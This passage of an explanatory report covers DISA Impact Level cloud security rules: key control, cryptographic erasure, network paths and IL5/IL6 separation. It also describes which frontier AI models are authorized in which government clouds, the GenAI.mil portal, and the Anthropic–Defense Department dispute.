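DISA counts cryptographic processes as properly separated if they do not mix different customers' keys and if a flaw in one process does not compromise other customers' keys.

A provider that wants an NSA evaluation first contacts DISA's cloud support office. The department then sends a request to NSA's director, who serves as the National Manager for National Security Systems and assigns it to agency teams. The evaluation takes at least three months.

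NSA discusses non-public design details with the provider and studies the documentation. It looks for weaknesses in the web interface that an attacker could use to take over an account, and for flaws in the wider cloud that could expose keys or data. It also confirms that the provider has the relevant certificates. NSA prefers to test the platform directly, but where that is not feasible it relies on the provider's statements. It records which method it used for each requirement and takes this into account in its findings.

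The evaluation ends with documentation and a "risk recommendation", which is less than a certificate. The guides are inconsistent about the evaluation's status. In one paragraph, DISA merely recommends that NSA evaluate these services. In its list of options, the provider guide specifies a service "evaluated and approved by NSA", while the mission owner guide specifies only one that NSA has evaluated. The provider guide describes no separate approval step, so the mission owner guide's wording is probably closer to what happens. An official choosing such a service should ask for NSA's findings and check which rest on testing and which on the provider's assurances.

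### Erasing data by destroying its key

Customer-controlled keys also let the department destroy data on hardware it does not own. In this process, called cryptographic erasure, the mission owner destroys every copy of a key so that nobody can read the data encrypted with it, even though that data is still on the disk.

It is especially useful after a data spill, when someone puts classified information or CUI on a system not authorized to hold it. In an ordinary data centre, technicians would take the affected disks offline and wipe them. That does not work well in a cloud, where other customers may be using the same disks. The storage software also copies data and moves the copies between disks, so it can be difficult or impossible to tell which disks hold the spilled data.

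DISA therefore requires cryptographic erasure for spills wherever the mission owner controls how its data is stored, as it does on rented infrastructure. The provider has that control for most finished applications, so the provider must supply tools that the mission owner can activate to encrypt and delete individual files, database records or fields.

The method works well only if there are many keys. Suppose an IL5 storage service holds 10,000 reports of 5 megabytes each, and an analyst saves a Secret paragraph in one of them by mistake. The mission owner wants to destroy that report and keep the other 9,999.

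| Keys in use | Reports per key | Other reports to re-encrypt first | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,999 | About 50 gigabytes |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 495 megabytes |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | None |

With a single key, the mission owner has to re-encrypt the other 9,999 reports under a new key before it can safely destroy the old one. The Secret paragraph remains readable until then. Destroying the old key also makes every earlier backup of the other reports unreadable. With one key per report, the mission owner destroys one key and loses only that report and any backups of it encrypted under the same key.

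DISA tells providers that one key "must not be used to encrypt all or large chunks" of a mission owner's data, but it does not say how large a chunk may be. The difficulty with using many keys is managing them. Storing them takes little space, since 10,000 AES-256 keys take up only 320 kilobytes.

What the mission owner can erase on its own also depends on which keys it controls. Cloud services often encrypt each file with its own key, encrypt those keys with one master key, and store the encrypted file keys beside the data. If the mission owner controls only the master key, it can erase everything at once by destroying it, but to erase a single report, it has to trust the provider to delete every copy of that report's key. In the example, the 10,000 keys give the full benefit only if the mission owner can destroy each one itself.

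Cryptographic erasure also conflicts with FedRAMP High's rule on lost keys, because erasure fails if any usable backup of the key survives. DISA requires key services to offer irreversible deletion, and the mission owner must accept the risk of destroying a key it later needs. If a service keeps deleted keys recoverable for a period by default, the data stays recoverable too, and the provider must disclose how long that period lasts.

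Destroying a key does not affect unencrypted copies. After a spill, the mission owner must also clear the data from places such as the memory of a running virtual machine, and deal with all backups and mirrored storage. If the data was never encrypted in storage, the mission owner must use whatever other deletion methods the service offers, which are less certain to work.

A mission owner that controls the encryption keys can clean up a spill without telling the provider that its systems hold classified data. If the data is unencrypted, the mission owner may have to weigh keeping the spill secret from the provider against the need for the provider's help.

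When a mission owner leaves a cloud service, it must cryptographically erase its encrypted data and backups. The provider must then delete the data or make it irretrievable. The provider also remains responsible for every storage device that held defense data. At IL4 and IL5, it must purge devices before reusing or disposing of them, and physically destroy any it cannot reliably clean.

### From the department's network to the cloud

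Most of the department's unclassified traffic travels over a network called NIPRNet, which is part of the DISN. A commercial cloud is outside NIPRNet and usually has its own connections to the internet, so an intruder in the cloud might be able to reach the department's network. A cloud access point is a guarded gateway between the cloud and the department's network.

For an IL5 service in a commercial data centre, a request normally follows this route:

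1. A user's computer on NIPRNet sends the request towards the service.
2. The request passes through a boundary cloud access point, which contains firewalls and intrusion-detection systems.
3. At a "meet-me point", where the two networks join, the traffic crosses to the provider's network. The link is typically a short fibre-optic cable between two routers in the same building. It can also be a dedicated long-distance circuit or a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel.
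4. The provider's network carries the request to the service, and the answer returns by the same route.

Users on the public internet must enter through NIPRNet's internet gateways and then pass through the access point. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement, for example for an application whose users are mostly outside the department.

The access point's firewall lets in replies to requests from the department's side. It blocks traffic initiated from the cloud unless that traffic is specifically authorized. DISA stresses that the access point protects the department's network, not the cloud application. Systems that mission owners build on rented infrastructure need their own firewalls and monitoring. For a finished application, the provider is mostly responsible for these protections.

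DISA asks for the access point to detect malware in unencrypted traffic. If a connection is encrypted all the way from the user to the service, the access point can detect little more than where the traffic is going, so some of the checking has to happen at the ends of the connection, where the data is readable.

DISA's guide notes that commercial services open to other customers can still be reached from the internet despite the private route, even if they hold an IL4 or IL5 authorization. The provider must show that nobody can use its network as a back door from the internet into NIPRNet. An IL5 service must also work fully for NIPRNet users if the department cuts off internet access during an attack or a conflict. At IL4, a mission owner that wants this capability has to put it in the contract.

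Responsibility for encryption changes along the way. The table covers IL4 and IL5 services in a provider's own data centres.

| Traffic | Who must encrypt it | What DISA requires |
|---|---|---|
| From a user to a finished application | Provider | FIPS-validated encryption from the user's device to the service's local network, in the application's own protocol or in a VPN |
| From a user to a system the mission owner built on rented infrastructure | Mission owner | The mission owner selects the method, which its own authorization covers |
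| From the mission owner's administrators to their cloud systems | Mission owner | An encrypted tunnel through the access point, from a fixed set of network addresses |
| From security software on the mission owner's machines to its control server | Mission owner | An encrypted connection |
| Between a provider's main and backup data centres | Provider | Protection on the provider's private network, or an end-to-end tunnel with FIPS-validated encryption if the traffic crosses the internet |

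DISA does not require separate encryption on the cable at the meet-me point. For a finished application, the encrypted connection between the user and the service already covers that cable. On rented infrastructure, the mission owner has to make sure its own encryption covers it.

The requirement in the first row ends at the service's local network. Beyond that point, the FedRAMP controls on data in transit still apply, and the 2023 baseline lets the provider choose between encryption and physical protection.

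For every type of service, the mission owner's authorization boundary under the guide includes the transit encryption that the mission owner uses and any encryption at rest that the mission owner manages. DISA's provisional authorization therefore covers neither, so the mission owner's authorizing official has to examine both. Two offices using the same IL5 service could protect their traffic quite differently.

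### Who may share the hardware at IL5

Cloud providers normally run many customers' virtual machines on the same servers and rely on software to keep them apart. If that software has a flaw, one customer might reach another's data. DISA also worries about legal seizure, since police who take a disk to get one customer's files could also get defense data stored on it.

At IL4, a provider can address these concerns with strong logical (software-based) separation. As evidence, DISA accepts encryption, access controls or both, together with monitoring that detects attempts to cross from one customer's environment into another's.

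The January 2025 guide contradicts itself on IL5. Its general introduction to separation permits logical separation, "and not necessarily physical separation", from non-defense cloud infrastructure at IL2, IL4 and IL5. But its list of IL5 requirements calls for physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, including state and local governments. The list allows software alone to separate the Defense Department from other federal agencies.

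Even the passage on IL5 is somewhat inconsistent. It first allows any type of cloud that restricts where data is located, then limits eligibility to private defense clouds and clouds reserved for the federal government.

According to a note under the list, the section is under review in coordination with NSA, based on CNSSP-32, a national policy on cloud security for national security systems. DISA promised an update in a quarterly release. It is unclear how the review ended, so a provider or mission owner has to check the release that governs its contract.

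Until a later release changes this, it is safer to read the guide as requiring physical separation for IL5. That requirement appears in the specific requirements for IL5 and again in the glossary's definitions of both kinds of eligible cloud. However, a provider could reasonably cite the general passage to support logical separation, and DISA might accept that in a particular authorization.

Physical separation here applies to infrastructure, which DISA defines as the servers, the storage, the network that connects them and the systems used to manage them. Below IL6, the room that houses this equipment is not a factor, so an IL5 service could run on dedicated racks in an ordinary commercial data centre. The stricter reading would still be expensive for an AI service, because the provider would need accelerators that serve only federal customers and may sit idle when those customers are not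 using them.

The guide also requires all IL5 data to stay under US jurisdiction. Provider staff with access to the data, or to the systems that hold it, must be "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Staff who can access customer data generally need a more thorough background investigation than those who cannot.

### IL6, a closed Secret network

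IL6 clearly requires physical separation. DISA requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for information classified at or above the level of the data. The service forms an enclave, a closed environment that contains only its own processing, storage and management systems. Defense and federal customers can share the enclave if they are logically separated from each other, but nobody else can use the hardware.

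Users reach the service through SIPRNet, the department's Secret-level counterpart to NIPRNet, or through circuits approved under CNSSP-11, the national policy on buying security products for national security systems. Another gateway protects the connection between SIPRNet and the service. DISA also allows an IL6 cloud with no connection to a wider Secret network.

On the department's own premises, the servers must be in a room approved for "open storage", which means the room is secure enough for classified material to be kept there without being locked in a safe. In a commercial company's building, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the facility clearance and checks the security assessment jointly with DISA.

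This creates a circular problem for a company's first IL6 service. The company needs a cleared facility to obtain a provisional authorization, and a classified contract to obtain the facility clearance. But the contracting rule normally requires the provisional authorization before the department awards a contract for cloud services. DISA acknowledges that a newcomer can obtain the authorization first only if another contract has already brought its service into a cleared facility. Companies that already do classified work therefore have a considerable advantage.

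Provider staff with access to the systems must be US citizens, normally with at least a Secret clearance. Administrators must also manage the service through the Secret network or dedicated Secret systems, so a company cannot run its IL6 cloud from the consoles it uses for commercial customers.

IL6 services must meet the Classified Information Overlay from CNSSI 1253 in addition to FedRAMP High and DISA's other additions. Where the settings differ, the overlay's take precedence. The provider is responsible for some of the overlay's controls and the mission owner for the rest.

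### When NSA-approved cryptography replaces FIPS modules

FedRAMP's 2023 baseline accepts either FIPS-validated or NSA-approved cryptography. At IL6, the choice depends largely on where the data travels. Locked rooms and cleared staff already keep outsiders away from data inside the Secret network, but on ordinary commercial lines, encryption may be the only thing that stops a foreign intelligence service from reading Secret data.

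DISA therefore calls for the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite when SIPRNet extends to a commercial provider's facility. The suite, NSA's list of public algorithms and key sizes for national security systems, is narrower than the range FIPS 140 allows. For example, a FIPS-validated module may use AES with 128-bit keys, but the CNSA suite requires 256-bit keys. DISA also requires the suite in the unusual case where users, such as senior officials with secure travel kits, reach SIPRNet over the internet. These users must connect through approved gateways.

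Products for national security systems have their own evaluation process under CNSSP-11, so using an algorithm from the suite does not by itself make a product NSA-approved. Similarly, using AES does not by itself make a module FIPS-validated.

Inside the Secret network, DISA requires FIPS-validated encryption for the mission owner's management and monitoring traffic. This is meant to enforce "need to know", the principle that a clearance does not entitle someone to see every secret at that level.

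DISA is less strict about the provider's own administrators. In an IL6 service on the department's premises, administrators at the same site may connect their management systems directly over the local Secret network. Those who manage the service from elsewhere over SIPRNet need a tunnel with FIPS-validated encryption.

The requirements are less clear for user traffic that never leaves the enclave. DISA's connection rules for IL6 do not require encryption for every link inside it. A finished application must encrypt data between the user's device and the service's local network, but that rule does not cover traffic between the servers behind it. The FedRAMP controls still apply to that traffic, but under the 2023 baseline a provider could choose physical protection instead of encryption, and a guarded room approved for Secret data is the natural place to do so. Unencrypted traffic between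 servers can therefore be compatible with DISA's guide at IL6, unless the classified overlay or the mission owner's authorizing official requires more.

The rules on keys apply to stored data at IL6 as at lower levels, so the mission owner should still be able to control and destroy the keys. DISA's requirement that data stored by finished applications have FIPS-validated encryption also covers IL6. For files in rented storage, the mission owner guide calls for encryption that complies with FIPS 140 for all kinds of defense data. Neither passage sets a separate standard for Secret information, so a provider also has to check the overlay and NSA's rules.

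## Which frontier models run at these levels, and in whose cloud?

By December 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia ran in services approved at IL5. OpenAI and Anthropic models also ran in clouds built for Secret and Top Secret data. In most cases a cloud provider, usually Amazon or Microsoft, runs a copy of the model inside its own authorized service, so the company that trained the model often does not hold the approval.

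Approval applies to the service rather than the model, as Anthropic tells its customers, so an agency has to rely on the service's operator for encryption. The same version of Anthropic's Claude model can run under the full IL5 rules in one cloud and outside FedRAMP in another.

The table lists the main services. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI run AI models for cloud customers, who send requests without managing the servers. GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's own website for AI tools.

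| Model family | Service | Operator | Highest level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | April 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT | ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | OpenAI supplies it; host cloud unclear | IL5 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT | Azure OpenAI in Azure Government | Microsoft | FedRAMP High and IL5 | August to September 2024 |
| OpenAI GPT | Azure OpenAI in the Secret and Top Secret clouds | Microsoft | IL6 and Top Secret | Early 2025 |
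| OpenAI GPT and GPT-OSS | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude | Claude for Government | Anthropic, on Palantir's platform | FedRAMP High | By autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | May 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude | Vertex AI | Google | FedRAMP High and IL2 | April 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude Gov | Amazon Bedrock in the Secret and Top Secret regions | Amazon | IL6 and Top Secret | By autumn 2026 |
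| Google Gemini | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Google | IL5 | December 2025 |
| SpaceX Grok | Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | SpaceX supplies it; host cloud unclear | IL5 | August 2026 |
| Meta Llama 3 | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | May 2025 |
| Nvidia Nemotron | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | Amazon | FedRAMP High and IL5 | June 2026 |

Most of these levels and dates come from announcements by the companies or the Defense Department. An official should check a level or date against the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public list of services, or DISA's catalogue before relying on it. The department has barred Claude from its contracts in a dispute described at the end of this section, so Claude's IL5 and IL6 approvals are currently of little use to the department.

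### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer themselves

OpenAI has its own FedRAMP approval, but only at Moderate. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, its chat product for organizations, and for its API Platform, which lets other software send requests to its models. FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules two months later, which is presumably why Perplexity's certification in the autumn could still count as the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules.

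OpenAI could not have received a High authorization through FedRAMP 20x, which does not yet offer one. The 20x rules for Moderate recommended validated cryptographic modules but did not require them, so an agency has to read OpenAI's documentation to find out whether OpenAI uses them.

OpenAI's own service is attractive because it gets new models quickly and offers government discounts. It had GPT-5.5 at the time of the April announcement, and Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models were also available there by early August. OpenAI waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month for government organizations and halves the usage charges for eligible ones. An agency with data on the border between Moderate and High therefore has some reason to grade it Moderate.

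For more sensitive work, OpenAI directs agencies to other companies' clouds. Its compliance table lists its own ChatGPT and API at FedRAMP Moderate. The table lists FedRAMP High and IL5 only for the API and Codex, its coding tool, in Amazon's GovCloud. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Gov, a chat application that an agency hosts itself and connects to Azure OpenAI. The agency is then responsible for the application, and Microsoft for the service that runs the model.

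Anthropic has a FedRAMP High product, Claude for Government, which is covered by the authorization of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes the product as a desktop application connected to a dedicated environment inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists it under Palantir's name, as part of "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services", so an official who searches there for Anthropic could easily miss it.

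Claude for Government accepts CUI and data that agencies rate high under FIPS 199. It is not an IL5 service, and Anthropic describes its use for classified work as a pilot. It also lacks some features of the commercial product, such as access through a web browser or a phone.

Anthropic's ordinary products have no FedRAMP authorization. These include the API that most software companies use and Claude Enterprise, the commercial product for organizations. Anthropic has applied for 20x Moderate for Claude Enterprise but has no confirmed date. In the meantime, it offers customers an outside firm's attestation that Claude Enterprise meets SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting CUI on non-federal systems. Anthropic says the attestation is not a government authorization and that customers have to decide for themselves whether it is enough.

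"Claude in Amazon Bedrock" and "Claude Platform on AWS" are easy to confuse because their names are similar and Amazon bills customers for both. With Claude in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the model in its own service, which holds FedRAMP High authorization in GovCloud. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own API, with payment through Amazon, and has no FedRAMP authorization. Buying a product through Amazon's online marketplace does not change its FedRAMP status.

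Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shows how much depends on the service behind the software. Suppose a programmer at an agency has the tool on a laptop. The level depends on where the agency has configured it to send requests:

- Through Bedrock in GovCloud, the requests go to a service with FedRAMP High and IL5.
- Through Bedrock in Amazon's ordinary US East and West regions, they go to a service with FedRAMP Moderate.
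- Through Anthropic's own commercial API, they go to a service with no FedRAMP authorization.

The program looks the same to the programmer in all three cases, so a wrong setting could send sensitive code to an unapproved service unnoticed, unless the agency blocks the other routes on its network.

### Models in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft was early to put a frontier model under these approvals. Its *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) announced in August that Azure OpenAI had joined the existing FedRAMP High authorization for Azure Government, the company's separate cloud for US government customers. An update on 3 September added IL4 and IL5.

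Azure Government already had a FedRAMP High authorization and a provisional authorization from DISA, so reviewers approved Azure OpenAI as an additional service under them, and Microsoft did not have to take a new cloud through the process. This gives large cloud providers a considerable advantage over an AI company that starts without any authorizations.

DISA authorized Azure OpenAI at IL6 for Microsoft's Secret cloud in early February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The service also received authorization for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud that year under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' policy for approving systems. Palantir was an early user in both clouds.

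From then on, OpenAI's models were available through Microsoft at every level from FedRAMP High to Top Secret. The 2024 announcement covers GPT-4o, but the text of the 2025 announcement gives no model versions for the classified clouds, so it is unclear how closely those clouds keep up with OpenAI's commercial releases.

### Models in Amazon's cloud

Amazon's GovCloud hosts the widest range of model families in the table. The first approvals there came in May 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) listed two Claude models and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. OpenAI's models and Nvidia's Nemotron models joined them on 25 June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

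Some of these models, including Llama 3, Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. Amazon can host them without the developer's help, and nobody needs to keep the weights secret. For Claude and GPT-5.4, Amazon's servers hold weights that the developers treat as among their most valuable property, so the weights need protection as well as the government's data.

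Amazon approves models for these levels one at a time, so a model can be running in GovCloud without being on the approved list. AWS (2026) reported in its late June newsletter that GPT-5.4, two sizes of GPT-OSS and four Nemotron models had received FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval. It described Claude Opus 4.8 only as "now available" in GovCloud, so that model may not have had the same approval at the time, though it may have gained it since. For current approvals, Anthropic refers customers to Amazon's list of services in scope.

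Amazon's coding tool Kiro also received FedRAMP High and IL4/5 authorization in GovCloud in June 2026. Kiro lets programmers choose among several models, including GPT-5.4, which runs on Bedrock. An agency that uses GPT-5.4 through Kiro therefore depends on two approvals, one for the tool and one for the model in Bedrock.

Amazon also hosts models for classified work. Anthropic lists Claude Gov, a separate family of models for national security customers, as available through Bedrock for classified environments. It says Claude is available in Amazon's Secret region, which it labels IL6, and in the Top Secret regions. Its product table marks the ordinary Claude models in Bedrock as "not included" for classified use, so the models in those regions are presumably the Gov versions.

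### Google's position

Google trains frontier models and runs a large cloud, so it can hold the approval for its own model. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* confirms that the Defense Department's special version of Gemini is cleared for IL5. Google also hosts Claude. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* announced FedRAMP High and IL2 approval for Claude on Vertex AI.

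Agencies reach that level by using Vertex AI with Assured Workloads, a Google feature that applies government security controls to a customer's part of the cloud. An ordinary Vertex AI account does not have the same protection by default. Defense users cannot use the service for CUI, because IL2 excludes it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the approval laid the groundwork for IL5, but it still states on its current page that Vertex AI is not an IL5 environment. A defense office with CUI could therefore use Gemini at IL5 in a Google service, but would need to go through Amazon to use Claude at the same level.

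Google also sells Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped cloud that runs on hardware with no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud. This suits the closed network IL6 requires, but a buyer should confirm with DISA which levels the product is authorized for and whether those authorizations cover Gemini.

### Newer models or a higher level

Agencies often have to choose between the newest model and the strictest approval. In late June 2026, GPT-5.4 was the OpenAI model with IL5 approval in GovCloud. OpenAI's own service had offered the newer GPT-5.5 since April, but at FedRAMP Moderate.

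Two clouds that both held FedRAMP High also differed in how recent their Claude models were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic then called its most intelligent model, was available on Vertex AI in April 2025. The approvals for GovCloud a month later covered the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) mentioned 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models only as possible later additions. However, GovCloud offered a higher Impact Level, IL5 compared with IL2 on Vertex AI.

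A delay of a few months matters more for AI than for most software because models improve quickly. It pressures agencies to accept a lower level, or to start using a model that is available in an authorized cloud but has not yet been approved itself. The delay varies, however. Anthropic says that Claude for Government, at FedRAMP High, typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release.

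### GenAI.mil

Most defense staff are likely to encounter these models through GenAI.mil. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War under an executive order, opened the site in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The site's first product was Gemini for Government. By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the site, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

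The department added two more products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT Mil is a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government is from Starshield AI, which NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* identifies as part of SpaceX's offering. Grok came from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

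Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Department of War press releases indicate Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all cleared IL5. The department described ChatGPT Mil as "accredited for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) at Impact Level 5", but its announcement did not name the cloud that hosts the product or the body that approved it. OpenAI's compliance table lists IL5 only for the API and Codex in GovCloud and omits ChatGPT Mil. The host could plausibly be Amazon's cloud or Microsoft's.

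The host's controls may help determine who can decrypt a saved conversation. Defense staff who only log in to GenAI.mil have no practical way to find out who can, so they have to trust the department's review.

At launch, the Department of War also promoted Gemini for Government's ability to check its answers against Google Search. This is useful, but it may send some text derived from a user's question to a search service. An authorizing official would want to know what those searches contain and whether they leave the IL5 environment, since a question about a military exercise can be revealing even without its attached documents.

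An announced product can take months to reach users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan for ChatGPT Mil on 9 February, and the product went live nearly seven months later. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) described months of security testing before the launch. The process took this long even though OpenAI was by then an established supplier and the product was only for unclassified work.

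### The agreements on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. It added Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, a few hours later. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the aim was to have several suppliers and avoid relying on any one. He also said that using open-source models was a new effort for the department.

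In its announcement, the Defense Department said that the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on IL6 and IL7 networks. It named no model, cloud service, date or authorization. Press coverage was less cautious and gave the impression that the companies' products had already passed the security checks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' AIs as "now approved" for those networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still finalizing the details.

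An agreement of this kind shows only that the department wants a company's technology on its classified networks and that the company is willing to supply it. DISA may not yet have authorized a particular service at IL6, and a mission owner may not yet have accepted the risk of using one. Both decisions depend on evidence about a specific system, including its encryption, and that evidence may not exist when the parties sign.

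The eight companies also started from different positions. Microsoft and Amazon already had Secret and Top Secret clouds with AI models in them. OpenAI's models had been in Microsoft's classified clouds since early 2025, so OpenAI could fulfil its agreement without building anything of its own. Nvidia's models could run in any cloud with suitable chips. A young company such as Reflection would probably need a partner with a cleared facility.

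Meta is not on the list, although its Llama models are approved at IL5 in GovCloud. Because the weights are public, a cloud provider could still host Llama on a classified network without an agreement between Meta and the department.

Outsiders know little about what the agreements contain. In its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Office of Senator Warren complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse of the tools. The complaint concerns limits on how the military may use AI, not encryption, but the secrecy affects both. It is unclear how many of the eight companies had a model running on a classified network under these agreements by December 2026.

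### What "IL7" means

DISA's scale ends at IL6 in its January 2025 guide, but the May announcement refers to "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" as if it were the next step. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". In practice it seems to mean Top Secret networks, including those that hold intelligence with further restrictions on who may see it.

The label is convenient because it lets officials describe the whole range of networks with one set of numbers. Unless a later release of the guide has added one, however, there is no published standard for this level, though the label implies one with encryption controls that build on IL6 as IL6 builds on IL5. Services at this level get their approval under the intelligence agencies' own rules, as Azure OpenAI did for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. Microsoft's announcement used "IL6" for the Secret cloud but only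 "Top Secret" for the other.

A company that advertises an "IL7 authorization" could therefore mean, for example, an approval under Directive 503, permission to operate on one agency's network, or just an agreement to supply the department. A buyer should ask which body approved the service and for what data. The approving body also matters for encryption, because it decides how to apply the rules for national security systems to a Top Secret system, and much of that guidance is not public.

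### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic is the main company missing from both GenAI.mil and the May agreements. The department had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil, and Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Then the two sides fell out over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

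In late February and early March 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a company from defense contracts. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for refusing to remove the limits. The government's lawyer told an appeals court that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

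The two designations rest on different laws, and the courts have reached different results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled one unlawful. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record of reasons as "slim". Michael responded a week later that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation in a 2-1 vote.

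Anthropic says the remaining restriction covers the use of Claude as a direct part of defense contracts and subcontracts. It does not apply to civilian agencies or to defense contractors' other work. It also does not change the FedRAMP and Impact Level approvals of the clouds that host Claude, because those approvals concern a service's security, not the Defense Department's willingness to buy from a supplier. A civilian agency can therefore still use Claude at FedRAMP High, but a defense office generally cannot put it into a contract, even in a cloud with IL5 approval.

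On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

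## What is encrypted inside a government deployment of a model?

In a government deployment, encryption protects a user's question on its way to the model and in any copy the service stores, but not while the model is processing it. The model weights pass through the same stages, though the cloud provider normally controls their encryption keys.

Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud is a useful example because AWS publishes a fair amount about it. Suppose an analyst in a defense office uses a chat application that the office built on rented GovCloud servers. The application sends the analyst's questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has IL5 approval in GovCloud.

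### A question's route to the model

The table follows one question from the analyst's computer to the model. Entries marked "Inference" are conclusions drawn from the rules or from how such systems usually work, because AWS does not publish those details.

| Place or link | Protection | Who holds the key | Main rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's computer, through the cloud access point, to the office's load balancer | TLS | The browser and the load balancer, for one session | The mission owner's own authorization | Inference; the office selects the method |
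| Load balancer to application server | A second TLS connection, or AWS's hardware encryption | Both ends, or AWS's hardware | The mission owner's own authorization | AWS documents both options |
| Application server to Bedrock's endpoint | TLS | Both ends, for one session | SC-8 and SC-13 | AWS documentation |
| Bedrock's endpoint to the servers that run the model | Probably TLS or hardware encryption | AWS | SC-8 | Inference |
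| Memory of those servers | Isolation; the running software sees readable data | Not applicable | No encryption control | AWS documents the isolation |
| The office's logs and chat history | Encryption at rest | The office, if it uses its own key | SC-28 and DISA's key rules | AWS documents the option |
| Copies that Bedrock keeps | Encryption at rest | Apparently AWS | SC-28 and DISA's key rules | AWS documents the copies; the key holder is an inference |

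The reply travels back over the same connections with the same protection.

The office's load balancer decrypts each request before passing it on, so it is the first place in the cloud where the question is readable. According to AWS's *Service Endpoints*, GovCloud customers who need FIPS 140-3 validated modules at this point must have their account team contact the load-balancing team. An office could therefore use only IL5-approved services and still lack validated encryption at its load balancer.

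The next link, from the load balancer to the application, is also easy to overlook. AWS's cloud servers run on the Nitro System, custom hardware and software that automatically encrypts traffic between many types of server. However, this encryption does not cover traffic that passes through a load balancer, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. The office can set up a second TLS connection for this link, or it can use VPC Encryption Controls, a feature from AWS (2025) that extends the hardware encryption to load balancers. The feature also lets customers find resources that allow unencrypted traffic, according to AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit*. The office would first need to check that the feature is available and authorized in GovCloud.

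The application then sends the question to a Bedrock endpoint, the network address where the service accepts requests. AWS lists two kinds of endpoint in GovCloud, an older "runtime" endpoint and a newer one for Mantle, the engine that runs GPT-5.4.

It is not entirely clear whether the connection to Mantle uses a validated module. AWS said in a GovCloud newsletter that it serves GPT-5.4 and the other new models on "FIPS-enabled endpoints". But Anthropic says in its setup instructions for Claude on Mantle that the family of internet addresses Mantle uses has "no FIPS endpoint variant". Both statements could be true if Mantle's ordinary address in GovCloud already uses a validated module, since a separate variant would then be unnecessary. The office should ask AWS for the module's certificate number.

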